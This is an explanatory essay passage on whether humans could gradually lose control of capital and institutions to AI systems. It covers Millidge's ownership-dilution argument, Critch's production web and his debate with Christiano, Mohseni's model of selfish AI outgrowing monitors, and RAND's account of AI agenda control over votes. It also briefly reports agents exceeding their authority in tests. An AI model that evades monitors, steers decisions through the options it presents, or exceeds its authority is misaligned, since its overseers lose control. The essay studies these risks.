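Jan Kulveit replied that people may struggle to keep their share while technology transforms the economy, and referred Davidson to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024). The essay compares humanity with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the government, and the new industries needed huge investments. Yet within 100 to 200 years the aristocracy had become a minor force at best in the countries that industrialised.

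One reason is that the form of capital changed. Factories and railways earned much more than farmland did, and many of the people who built them had started with little. An aristocrat who sold land and spread the money across established companies, as an index fund does today, could still have missed much of the growth. Beren points out that most of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new companies. Some of these hardly need investors. A mill owner who starts with a small loan can pay for a second mill from the profits of the first, so nobody else gets the chance to buy in.

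Landowners also found it hard to charge what their land was worth to an industrialist. A lord who had rented out the same wheat field for 30 years knew how much a farmer could afford. He didn't know what a factory owner could pay, so he might accept 200 pounds a year from someone who would make 2,000 on the site. Beren expects human investors to misjudge AI-run businesses in the same way. If those businesses are independent, they keep the difference and reinvest it.

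He argues that even a leak of 1 per cent would eventually dilute the original owners to almost nothing. How fast this happens depends on how much new wealth newcomers capture. Suppose the economy doubles, newcomers take a fraction *L* of the new wealth, and existing owners divide the rest in proportion to what they already have. If humans held a share *h* before the doubling, they now hold

(*h* + (1 − *L*)*h*)/2 = *h*(1 − *L*/2).

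The table starts with humans owning everything and assumes that every newcomer is an AI system that belongs to nobody.

| Newcomers' share of new wealth | Human share after 5 doublings | After 10 doublings | After 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 10% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 50% | 24% | 6% | 0.3% |

An economy takes about 230 years to double ten times if it grows at 3 per cent a year, but only ten years if it doubles every year. Beren thinks newcomers probably capture more than half of new value today, which would put humans in the bottom row.

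But today's newcomers are people, as they were in the Industrial Revolution. If humans own a fraction *f* of the new businesses, their share of all wealth moves towards *f*, however fast old fortunes disappear. If humans own every new business, their share stays at 100 per cent.

The argument therefore depends on AI systems owning themselves. Beren himself sees little direct economic incentive to build such systems, because a system that follows its owner's wishes is more useful to the owner. He expects them to arise from mistakes, from people who want to do harm, or from companies allowing a little more autonomy each year. He proposes preventing populations of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. His view is closer to Davidson's than his title suggests, because both think humans keep control of capital as long as AI systems own none, though Beren also doubts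 how much control investors have over the businesses they own.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* thought that aligned AI could protect the human share even if independent AI systems were legal. The commenter imagined aristocrats who owned 90 per cent of the capital and had 90 per cent of all industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. These aristocrats would probably have kept their share, because the people who understood factories would have been on their side.

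### Which people could buy in

Davidson similarly replied to Kulveit that people would not have to rely on index funds, because AI advisers could invest for them as venture capitalists do for clients today. A co-author of Kulveit's answered that good advice doesn't help people who are legally barred from investing in a company. At the time, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. The co-author blamed this mostly on rules that protect small investors and on regulation that discourages companies from selling shares to the public.

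Another participant pointed out that such rules would shut out AI systems at least as firmly. The co-author thought that a few AI systems inside a successful company could copy themselves and build on their advantage, but the other participant saw no reason they would outpace people who had the same access and AI help of their own. Davidson concluded that restricted access would mainly concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest. The effect could be very large, since over 30 years 100 dollars grows to about 430 dollars at 5 per cent a year and about 6,600 at 15 per cent.

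The economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth concentrates over the generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) think he was probably wrong about the past, when capital still needed workers. A workshop with ten carpenters and ten hammers gains little from an eleventh hammer but a lot from an eleventh carpenter. As the rich bought more hammers, each hammer earned its owner less and each carpenter earned more.

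Full automation would remove this correction, because the owner could buy machines to swing the hammers. Forethought's interview with Trammell, *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, also discusses how inheritance grows more important once nobody can work their way up. In Trammell and Patel's most extreme forecast, the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors control all the galaxies. According to *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, Better Than Random's review of their essay, Trammell and Patel also worry that AI companies increasingly raise money privately, which shuts out everyday investors.

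The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an argument with a different result. If everyone has equally good AI advisers, everyone earns the same return. Someone with $1,000 and someone with $1 billion might both become a hundred times richer, and the second would still have a million times as much as the first. Inequality would stay roughly where it was when human work stopped paying. Humans are the owners in both forecasts, which differ on how few owners there will be.

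### Keeping what one owns

Kulveit's second objection was that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does now, since property already depends completely on the state. Kulveit replied that a worker who loses their savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. If nobody could earn wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position. A 1 per cent chance of confiscation each year means a 63 per cent chance of at least one confiscation in a century.

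Many elites have had their property confiscated. One reader of Beren's essay listed conquest, land reform, communism and fascism among the typical outcomes for the old rulers of industrialising countries. In those cases, other people took the property. Confiscation would take property from humans altogether only if the state stopped serving any human or AI systems gained political rights. One forum commenter imagined 8 trillion AI workers outvoting 8 billion people and taxing land so heavily that humans die out. Another expected AI systems much smarter than people to acquire everything legally, through small print, manipulative advertising and lobbying. An honest AI adviser could read the small print for its client, so this danger is greatest for people whose advisers are worse than their opponents' or do not really work for them.

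### Taxes on machine income

Most governments would need new taxes even to pay for what they do today. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a fraction of national income:

(1 − *α*)/(1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)).

*α* is the share of income that goes to capital, and *ε* measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. With *ε* at 0.5, labour taxes can raise at most 46 per cent of national income when capital gets 40 per cent of it. That limit falls to under 10 per cent when capital gets 90 per cent, and to zero when capital gets everything.

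Governments could tax companies' profits, the owners' wealth or the machines. Irwin and colleagues favour a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. At a rate of 10 per cent, an AI company would pay ten cents on every dollar's worth of tokens it sold. The cloud companies that run the models would count the tokens and report the total. Each country could tax the AI used within its borders, which would help poorer countries that rent it from abroad. AI companies would also gain less by moving their profits to a tax haven.

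Only final consumers would pay the token tax, so that it doesn't discourage investment. A company that used AI to serve other companies would not pay it. This makes sense while people do most of the consuming. Korinek and Lockwood also describe a later stage in which AI systems consume as well as produce, and governments have to decide how much AI-held capital to take. Irwin and colleagues leave that stage aside as an extreme forecast, but it matters most for the human share. An AI-run business that sold only to other businesses and reinvested everything could grow for decades without paying the tax.

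Trammell and Patel want a progressive tax on capital itself. They want it to be global because owners can move capital out of a country if only that country taxes it. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, quotes them as calling it "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme". Any of these taxes would give the state money that no citizen had earned, much as oil does. Irwin and colleagues therefore want governments to pass such laws while they still have reasons to look after citizens.

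### Should AI systems own property?

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed giving some AI systems the right to make contracts and hold property. This is meant to allow repeated trade between humans and AI, so that an AI system has something to lose by fighting. Suppose an AI system earns 10 units a year from trading with people and values that future income at 100 units. If it could seize 50 units by force but would then never trade again, it does better to keep trading. Matthew Barnett supports a similar approach in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), which contrasts it with the usual plan of containing AI systems that humans cannot trust.

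Such rights would immediately lower the human share by creating owners who are not human. People might accept that in return for a smaller risk of losing everything. But the bargain depends on what people have to sell. If the trade in the example shrank to 2 units a year, the AI system would value that trade at 20 and could gain by seizing the 50 instead. Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable systems from their argument because these "may simply not need anything from humans".

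AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) describes how humans might remain owners even if machines do all the earning. In the interviewer's outline, AI systems are better than people at some things and worse at others for several decades, so they have to work with people and join the same property system. By about 2100 they do nearly all the work, and humans live on the income from land and companies.

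American law does not currently treat AI systems as holders of rights. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, which rules out an AI director. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, in which software can make decisions that managers would normally make, but only the organisation has legal standing. Some legal scholars argue that software could already control a company through private agreements, without any law granting it personhood. In a non-binding recommendation in 2017, the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic person" for purposes of liability.

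*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, mainly to establish who is responsible when one of many interacting AI systems causes harm. AI systems would run the A-corp, but its owners would have to be identifiable people listed in a public register. The company could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Whenever an AI system acted for the company, it would present a digital certificate that a bank or supplier could check before accepting the order. Courts could confiscate the assets of an A-corp that broke the law.

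An A-corp formally leaves the human share at 100 per cent, and its owners can take the profits or close it down. But Arbel and colleagues expect that an owner might sometimes let the AI managers use some of the company's assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary. If an A-corp earns 100 units and its managers spend 30 on projects that no person wants, humans control only 70 per cent of that income, even though they own the whole company. Davidson's copying argument suggests that this salary would be small unless the managers were hard to replace.

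Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. They answer that without A-corps, the profits from automation may well go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax the A-corps' registered assets and share out the money, possibly with less harm to production than when they tax people, since AI systems may have no preference for leisure. Voters could also ban A-corps from critical industries or limit their size until they had earned trust. All of this assumes that voters keep their power, and the evidence about rulers who no longer need workers gives some reason to doubt that. Still, the answer is reasonable as a comparison between two automated economies, because a government can tax and regulate a registered company with a named owner far more easily than an anonymous AI system with a hidden account.

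### When people have little left to sell

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models bargaining over resources between humans and an AI population with its own goals. The relationship is mutualistic if both sides are better off than they would be without the other. For humans, this means being better off than before AI, when they had all the resources but used them less productively. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need only a tenth of them to be as well off as before.

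The key quantity is *θ*, the fraction of its output that the AI could still produce without people. If *θ* is 0.7, human cooperation is worth 30 per cent of the AI's output, so an AI that cares nothing for people might give up as much as 30 per cent of resources to get it. People need 10 per cent to be as well off as before, so a deal can benefit both sides, provided that it also gives people enough to keep working. If *θ* rises to 0.95, cooperation is worth only 5 per cent, and no deal that the AI would accept leaves people as well off as before. The condition for a deal includes the AI's dependence on people but not its capability.

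Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Bargaining guarantees them only what they would have if talks failed, and that may be less than they had before AI, since the AI might outbid them for land and energy. Threatening the AI with losses can help. In the example with *θ* at 0.95, people who could destroy 8 per cent of the AI's potential output could bargain for up to 13 per cent of resources. But as the AI produces more, the same amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of its output.

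Competition among AI systems raises the human share as long as those systems still need people. If several of them want the same human partners, they bid against each other until people receive the full value of their cooperation, which is 30 per cent of resources in the first case and 5 per cent in the second. The human share falls when an AI system can buy the same input from several groups of people, because the groups undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. A small group that controlled something irreplaceable, such as chips, could do well while everybody else lost out.

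Once an AI needs nothing from people, they depend on how much the AI cares about them, and Mohseni shows how selection can work against AI systems that care. Suppose some systems leave a tenth of their resources to humans and others leave nothing, and each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps. The selfish kind spreads unless its average penalty is at least a tenth of its resources. If monitors catch half of the selfish systems and take 30 per cent of what they have, the average penalty is 15 per cent and the generous kind wins. If monitors catch only a quarter, the average penalty is 7.5 per cent and the selfish kind takes over. When the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, detection gets worse as selfishness spreads. If the average penalty starts at 15 per cent, the selfish kind takes over once it makes up more than a third of the population.

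Mohseni assumes that AI systems will steadily become less dependent on people and that the variants that keep more resources will succeed. Developers might select for obedience instead, which the model represents as another kind of penalty. The model also starts with an AI population that can hold resources, so it does not explain how capital would leave its human owners. Mohseni accepts that if AI remains a tool, the second party in the model is the people who control the AI, and the same equations describe how a few owners might treat everyone else.

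The model's measure of success also differs from the human share of resources. With *θ* at 0.7, people could hold 15 per cent of all resources and still be better off than before AI. Mohseni would count this as mutualism, while Kulveit and colleagues would call it relative disempowerment.

### Would a smaller share be so bad?

Barnett agrees with Beren that humans will probably lose relative power, even with strict regulation, but doubts that this would be a disaster if it happened peacefully. Aristocrats lost relative power as industry made society richer, and few people now regret it. Many aristocrats gained, and some became industrialists. A family's estate could keep growing even as its share of the economy shrank. Barnett adds that AI systems may deserve moral consideration, as the aristocrats' tenants did.

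Readers of Beren's essay disagreed about how the aristocrats had fared. One said that the heirs of European nobles were still very rich on average. Another answered that this counted only the survivors. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles among 170 to 190 million people, and far fewer of their descendants live on rents from land today. Neither reader had figures tracking the families over time, so the history is better evidence that aristocrats lost relative power than it is for any claim about how the typical aristocrat fared.

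In another discussion, a critic asked Barnett what people would offer in trade once machines did everything better. He replied that they could trade land, businesses and investments, much as pensioners live on savings today. He argued that the law could protect these people, as it already protects each individual from the rest of society, which is far stronger. But the people who enforce the law also need its protection, and AI systems that enforced human property rights might not. Someone answered Barnett by asking whether chimpanzees could ever have made a law that kept humans out of their forests. The same person pointed out that people can live on investments in the long run only if they earn as much on them as AI systems earn on theirs, because otherwise AI systems eventually own nearly everything.

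Another critic thought Barnett was surrendering in advance to whoever took over, and asked if he could have all of Barnett's belongings. He wanted to know whether the new owners of the world would care about humans, and we can't learn that from the aristocrats' wealth or their decline.

An aristocrat who lost an estate could at least look for a job. Mohseni mentions the horses and mules of the United States, which had no such alternative, and most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Unlike people, these animals had no property to live on, so people who own property would face the same danger only if they lost it or could no longer decide how to use it.

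## Can the people at the top lose control of what they own?

A person could legally own a company and still be unable to stop it, sell its machines or collect its profits. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described how this might happen to a large part of the economy in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

### The production web

Critch's story begins with several technology companies selling management software. The software studies a firm's cash flow, working methods and messages, then recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff for them and even settle quarrels. Firms that automate more of their management close deals faster, handle more deals at once and negotiate more inventively.

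In time the most automated firms trade mostly with one another. They supply materials, property, construction and power, and new manufacturers use robots to build almost anything else. Together they form what Critch calls a production web, which can run without input from other companies. Board members can't tell whether the firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are certain that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, the factories are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The firms then use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, until humans die out.

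No AI system in the story plans a takeover. Critch attributes the outcome to competitive pressure to produce. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues in much the same way whoever takes part. For example, replacing a ruthless manager with a kinder one changes little if a more ruthless firm then wins the contract.

### Why would the shareholders stop being paid?

Paul Christiano, who set out the strategy-stealing argument, objected that a company whose AI served its shareholders would do nearly everything that Critch's firms do. It would automate, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as it could. Competition explains why such firms produce and reinvest so much, but not what happens to the proceeds. Christiano asked Critch to describe the decision by which an AI chief executive stops benefiting the owners. If food and oxygen were running out, an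 AI that worked for people would work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity. It could also explain to the board where things were heading.

Critch answered that the board would have given up those meetings. In this scenario, the directors at first hold regular check-ins with their AI chief executive to correct its course. The check-ins slow the company down, so the directors tell it to act without them. The AI, which follows instructions throughout, warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may get in the way of one.

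Critch also treated alignment as a matter of degree, because small imperfections can add up over many decisions. If each decision kept 99.99 per cent of the match between what a company does and what its owners want, 37 per cent would remain after 10,000 decisions and practically nothing after a million. This assumes that the errors accumulate, but owners who still check in on the company in some way can correct some of them when they notice a bad year.

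Christiano thought that the AI chief executive in this story was plainly misaligned. A system that takes someone's property and won't return it when asked, or that behaves well only while someone is checking, has the kind of fault that alignment research exists to prevent. He agreed that companies might use such systems anyway, because the systems would appear to do a good job and keep the board happy. Both men thought that commercial pressure could put dangerous systems in charge of companies. They disagreed about whether to call the fault misalignment, and about whether one additional researcher would do more good by making AI systems more obedient or by helping companies and countries bargain.

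Critch had a broader answer too. Entities with no plan for their resources except to acquire more tend, he said, to outcompete those that want something else as well, such as good relationships between people and their children. Christiano replied that this would happen very slowly. Suppose that savers on average reinvest 99 per cent of their income and one person reinvests 95 per cent at the same rate of return. By the time the economy has grown 10,000 times larger, that person's share of it will have changed by a factor of

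10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69.

The person has lost about a third of their share, while Christiano roughly estimated a loss of half. Either loss is small for a period of so much growth.

Critch accepted that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years. He imagined two societies that both want to preserve human values. One develops a business culture focused only on efficiency and pulls ahead. The other keeps up by copying this culture or investing in it. The two business cultures now share a goal, and Critch expected them to cooperate with each other better than the societies around them do.

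Christiano asked for a concrete case, such as one in which the United States and China both make widgets. An American firm that gave away its methods to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold them, and selling them would also be better for Americans. He saw no reason for the two industries to cooperate more closely than their countries' interests required. Critch suggested that automated monopolies might agree to charge each other lower prices when both gained from it. But a deal that makes both companies richer doesn't explain why the shareholders of both end up with nothing. Critch's story gives a believable reason for boards to loosen their supervision, but it doesn't explain why a company would eventually refuse its owners unless some system puts another aim ahead of theirs.

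### What managers have already taken from shareholders

Shareholders gave up running large companies long before AI. In a 1932 study of the 200 largest American companies outside banking, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means judged that managers, who usually owned little of the stock, controlled 44 per cent of the companies. Shares in those companies were spread among so many people that no owner had enough to take charge.

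Small shareholders also have little reason to try. Someone who owns a ten-thousandth of a company and spends 1,000 dollars uncovering a million dollars of waste gets back only 100 dollars. The shareholders as a group would be better off if somebody investigated, but each one does better by leaving it to the others.

In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling worked out what this costs. Suppose a founder considers spending 10,000 dollars of the company's money on a grand office that he values at 5,000. He won't do it if he owns the whole company, but if he has sold 80 per cent of the shares, the office costs him only 2,000, so he buys it. Investors expect this and pay less for the shares. They also pay for auditors, and the founder may accept limits on his behaviour to reassure them. Jensen and Meckling used the term "agency costs" for the sum of what the owners spend on monitoring, what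 the manager spends on reassurance, and the loss that remains despite both.

The power that shareholders lost went to other people, the managers, and an investor who buys enough shares can dismiss them. The history supports part of Critch's story, because it shows that owners can lose day-to-day control without any change in legal ownership. It includes no example of a company that neither its owners nor its managers could control.

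AI might return some control to shareholders. An aligned AI manager wouldn't spend company money on a grand office, and a cheap AI adviser could read the accounts for an investor with ten shares. But the software would take its instructions from whoever ran the company. If it obeyed the executives, they would no longer depend on employees who might report them, and shareholders could lose more control to them, though power would again stay with humans.

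One participant in the discussion of Critch's story pointed out that a company can raise its share price and still harm its shareholders, for instance by poisoning the town where they live. A rising share price can also hide a loss of control. Shareholders usually can't order a company to pay them a dividend, although they can replace the directors who refuse. Any of them can sell for cash, but that cash comes from the next shareholder, so as a group they receive nothing until the company pays out. A firm in the production web could reinvest every dollar for 30 years while its rising share price made its owners feel rich.

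A vote by the owners to be paid would show whether they still controlled the company. If the company paid, they had kept control all along. If the directors refused and a court forced them to pay, people would still be deciding. Humans would have lost control only if the directors, the courts and the police all failed to get the money out.

### Do leaders run their organisations?

Jan Kulveit thinks leaders mostly serve their organisations in exchange for power and status. In his view, they make this trade largely unconsciously and come to believe sincerely that what suits the organisation is right. They still pursue some personal wishes, and they avoid gross harm to the shareholders or citizens they are meant to serve.

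He therefore expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution rather than any particular person. If they served the president, the United States would change from a republic into a personal dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would resist. If they served the state in general, he thinks humans would end up approving decisions they had no real part in.

Tom Davidson asked what would make AI systems loyal to the state in a way that disempowered its leaders, and why those leaders wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals. He also asked why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. Kulveit's two cases leave out an arrangement that most democracies already have, in which officials obey a minister on some matters and a court or parliament on others. AI systems could in principle follow the same rules,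 but somebody would have to write them in enough detail and keep the power to change them.

The defender who called the world highly dysfunctional made the stronger claim that bureaucracies and automated decision systems already hold power. Suppose a computer wrongly refuses a woman's disability payment. The clerk can't override it, the clerk's manager doesn't know how it works, and her appeal goes back to the same computer. Under this procedure, nobody in the building decided to refuse her. But a minister could order the department to change the program, and a court could order the department to pay her. The procedure has power over the woman and the clerk because people with more power have left it in place, through neglect or because it saves money.

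*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people in such cases as having meaningful agency if, through suitable institutions, they can shape important aims, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. They don't have to supervise every action or understand every part of the machinery, and depending on AI or delegating to it for a time doesn't by itself count as a permanent loss of agency. The paper uses a number between 0 and 1 for how much agency people have at a given time, and a separate probability for whether they will keep it or get it back. A country that let software run its benefits system might have a low score for current agency but a high probability of regaining it, if ministers could still replace the software within a year.

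By this standard, existing bureaucracies are weak evidence that humans have permanently lost control of anything, but better evidence that organisations can drift a long way before anyone with the power to correct them bothers to. The danger would grow if correcting them became harder each year, for example because a department had dismissed everyone who knew how to process a claim by hand.

### The kings who became figureheads

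Kulveit uses the British crown as an example of formal power without real power. The country's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in the duties and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he no longer has much say in the rates or in how the revenue is used. Kulveit suggests that humans could likewise remain the nominal owners of income they don't control.

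Someone else in the discussion objected that kings hadn't lost their power quietly. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed. His son recovered the throne by accepting more limits, and James II lost it after defying Parliament again. The American colonies won independence from George III by war, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British monarchs, aware of these examples, gave up their remaining power when Parliament asked. In this account, the AI equivalent would be a violent takeover of a few countries followed by peaceful surrender in the others, which is much closer to the familiar fear of AI takeover than to a gradual loss of power.

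Another participant thought that medieval kings had never held as much power as they claimed. They depended on great landowners, who valued the royal court as a place to settle disputes and could remove a king who became too unpopular. In China, powerful lords or generals similarly removed emperors they decided had lost the right to rule.

In each of these cases, other humans took over, first lords, generals or members of Parliament, and eventually voters. The crown's decline supports Kulveit's point that people can keep a title after losing the power that came with it. It is also a reason not to rely too heavily on self-interest, because Charles I had good reason to keep his power and an army to defend it, and still lost. But he lost to people who wanted power for themselves and organised to get it. AI systems would need aims of their own to take power as Parliament did.

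### Asking for advice

Greenblatt expects people at the top to avoid losing control as the kings did, partly by asking AI advisers where an arrangement will lead. They would want their organisation's AI to be honest with them, even if it was honest with nobody else, and they could vote to change course when it reported a problem. If a few organisations still slipped out of control, everyone else could take them to court. Even if that failed, those organisations would probably take only part of the world's resources.

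He did expect some people to be deceived. A group that wanted power might cut others off from good AI advice or tamper with it, and if this worked, power would concentrate in that group. But he doubted that very powerful people would let their own organisations deceive them before they had asked anyone's opinion.

Carl Shulman made a similar argument about governments in reply to Critch. On his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced about two-fifths of the world's output in 2021. Governments like these regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. As long as their AI advisers did not blatantly lie about a coming extermination, leaders would learn that they were going to die along with everyone else, and would have the force to intervene. Shulman thought it possible, though unlikely, that the United States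 and China would knowingly take enormous risks despite good advice. Critch was less confident, and gave at least a 10 per cent chance this century to a race between cultures in which humans gradually give up control and go extinct, compared with about 3 per cent at most for a takeover by a single system.

An AI's advice protects people only if it is right. Another participant imagined military leaders who see their AI do well at many tasks and wrongly assume it would handle a crisis equally well. The AI honestly recommends publicly threatening immediate retaliation, the other side's AI has given the same advice, and the two countries destroy each other. Shulman replied that an AI capable enough to be given such authority should be able to forecast the danger. One defender of the gradual account had a reason to doubt this. Companies might build systems that excel at profitable work but are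 poor at foreseeing slow political change, which is hard to learn from training data.

Leaders also have to want good advice. One of Kulveit's co-authors asked why politicians so often appoint or listen to bad advisers when better ones are available. Davidson agreed that this was a problem, and thought advisers were more likely to leave out a warning about a disappointing future than a warning that everybody would die. Advisers might therefore not warn leaders about a large fall in the human share, which could happen while the leaders stayed rich.

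An owner might also hear an accurate warning and carry on. Suppose an index fund owns 1,000 companies worth one unit each. Every time a company removes a human check on its AI, its value rises by 3 per cent, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it permanently stops obeying its owners. After each company has removed 50 checks, about 605 of them still obey. Those are worth 4.4 units each, so the fund holds about 2,650 units instead of 1,000. If the other 395 have grown just as fast, they hold about 1,730 units that no human controls. The fund's investors are much richer than if the companies had kept the checks, but the human share of the total value has fallen to about 60 per cent.

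Honest advice wouldn't stop investors who cared only about their average return, because each removal increases it. Greenblatt could reasonably reply that people would notice the first few runaway companies and act against them, and that someone whose whole fortune was in one company would be more careful. Still, if spreading investments makes the loss of any one company easy to accept, the example shows how self-interest can produce a bad result overall even when it works for each investor.

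All of these replies about advice assume that AI systems do what their principals want. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had exceeded their authority during tests, so alignment cannot be assumed and developers still have to achieve it.

### Who sets the options?

Even an honest adviser has to leave things out. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), Moon and Boudreaux of RAND, an American research organisation, treat these omissions as one of three ways AI can reduce people's collective control. Their model is based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions.

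The model's central idea is the decisive coalition, a set of members who get their way whenever they all agree. A minimal coalition is a decisive one that would stop being decisive if it lost any member. On a board of five that decides by majority, any three directors form a minimal coalition, so there are ten minimal coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

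The first mechanism is disenfranchisement, in which organisations automate people out of decisions. If the board shrank from five people to three, a minimal coalition would need two people instead of three, and if it shrank to one, that person would decide everything.

The second is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems join the group that decides. The table shows how the ten minimal coalitions change as AI systems take over seats on the board of five.

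| Seats held by AI | Minimal coalitions of humans only | Mixed | AI systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

With two AI members, the three humans can still decide anything, but only if they all agree. With three AI members, the AI systems can pass anything without the two remaining humans, who can no longer pass anything by themselves. Going from two AI members to three therefore matters far more than going from none to one. If the AI members were copies of one system and always voted together, two of them would need only one human's vote to pass a decision.

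The third mechanism is agenda control, in which an AI system has no vote but shapes the options people see. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, calls this the most subtle of the three, because people don't know about the options the system has left out.

A textbook example from social choice theory shows how much power an AI assistant can have if it chooses the order of votes. Three directors have to choose between plans *A*, *B* and *C*. The first ranks them *A*, *B*, *C*, the second *B*, *C*, *A*, and the third *C*, *A*, *B*. Two of the three prefer *A* to *B*, two prefer *B* to *C*, and two prefer *C* to *A*. The assistant schedules a vote between two plans, and the winner then faces the third. If *A* faces *B* first, *A* wins and then loses to *C*. If *B* faces *C* first, *B* wins and then loses to *A*. If *A* faces *C* first, *C* wins and then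 loses to *B*. The assistant can get any of the three plans chosen, even though only humans vote and they all vote sincerely.

Counting who votes would miss this, so an organisation using the model would also have to record who draws up the choices. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The override rate is hard to interpret on its own, because a manager who accepts 99 recommendations in 100 may have stopped thinking or may have an excellent adviser. One way to find out would be to slip in some bad recommendations and see whether the manager catches them.

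In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux describes this as a world where AI systems are in control and humans can't recover, because the systems would have to choose to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly and complicated. But the coalition could also be the founders of one company or a single general, whom social choice theorists would call a dictator. The end state therefore covers both power concentration and total human disempowerment, depending on who or what is in the coalition.

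Moon and Boudreaux have provided a way to measure the loss of control, but they haven't estimated how far it has gone. Boudreaux said they were developing audits to show how a new AI model affects human decision-making. Until such audits exist, no one can use Moon and Boudreaux's model to determine whether Kulveit or Greenblatt better describes a modern boardroom.

### What people do with a chatbot

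*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about how individuals defer to AI. The researchers studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Several of them work at Anthropic, and one of them, Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers looked for conversations that might leave people with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't their own, or with actions that didn't fit their values. A severe case of false belief would be an AI confirming a user's delusion about a government plot. Users risked adopting value judgements that weren't their own when they asked the AI to decide what is right and wrong, and risked acting against their values when they handed over personal decisions. Many users asked for romantic messages and appeared to send them word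 for word. Losing a skill or trusting an expert didn't count by itself.

One version of Claude removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. The table gives the main rates.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe risk to value judgements, or to actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% each |
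| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs and acted on them | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. The rate of moderate or severe risk was about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle but below 1 per cent in those about software development, which made up around 40 per cent of use.

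The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking the chatbot's advice may never return to say so. The figures for risk could be off in either direction. More than 95 per cent of the AI's ratings came within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the AI could still rate a moderate case as severe. When the true rate is below one in a thousand, even a few false alarms can change the estimate a good deal.

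Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate. The researchers couldn't say why, though the kinds of people who left ratings may have changed. Users also gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained its chatbot on such ratings could therefore make it worse at protecting people's judgement, much as in Davidson's story about flattering AI.

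The study concerns people's beliefs, values and actions, and doesn't measure who controls resources. A man who lets a chatbot write his love letters still decides what happens to his savings. Sharma and colleagues suggest that work could link these effects on people to control of resources. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will compete with teams of humans and AI. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects values their human members don't hold, important work could drift away from what people want while humans are still doing part of it.

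Directors and ministers may defer to AI less than someone who asks a chatbot for help with a break-up, because they have staff to challenge its advice, or they may defer more, because they have less time for each decision. Researchers could find out by following executives who use AI advisers, recording how often they reject a recommendation, and checking whether the company then carries out their decisions.

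## Can rivals agree to keep humans in control, and at what cost?

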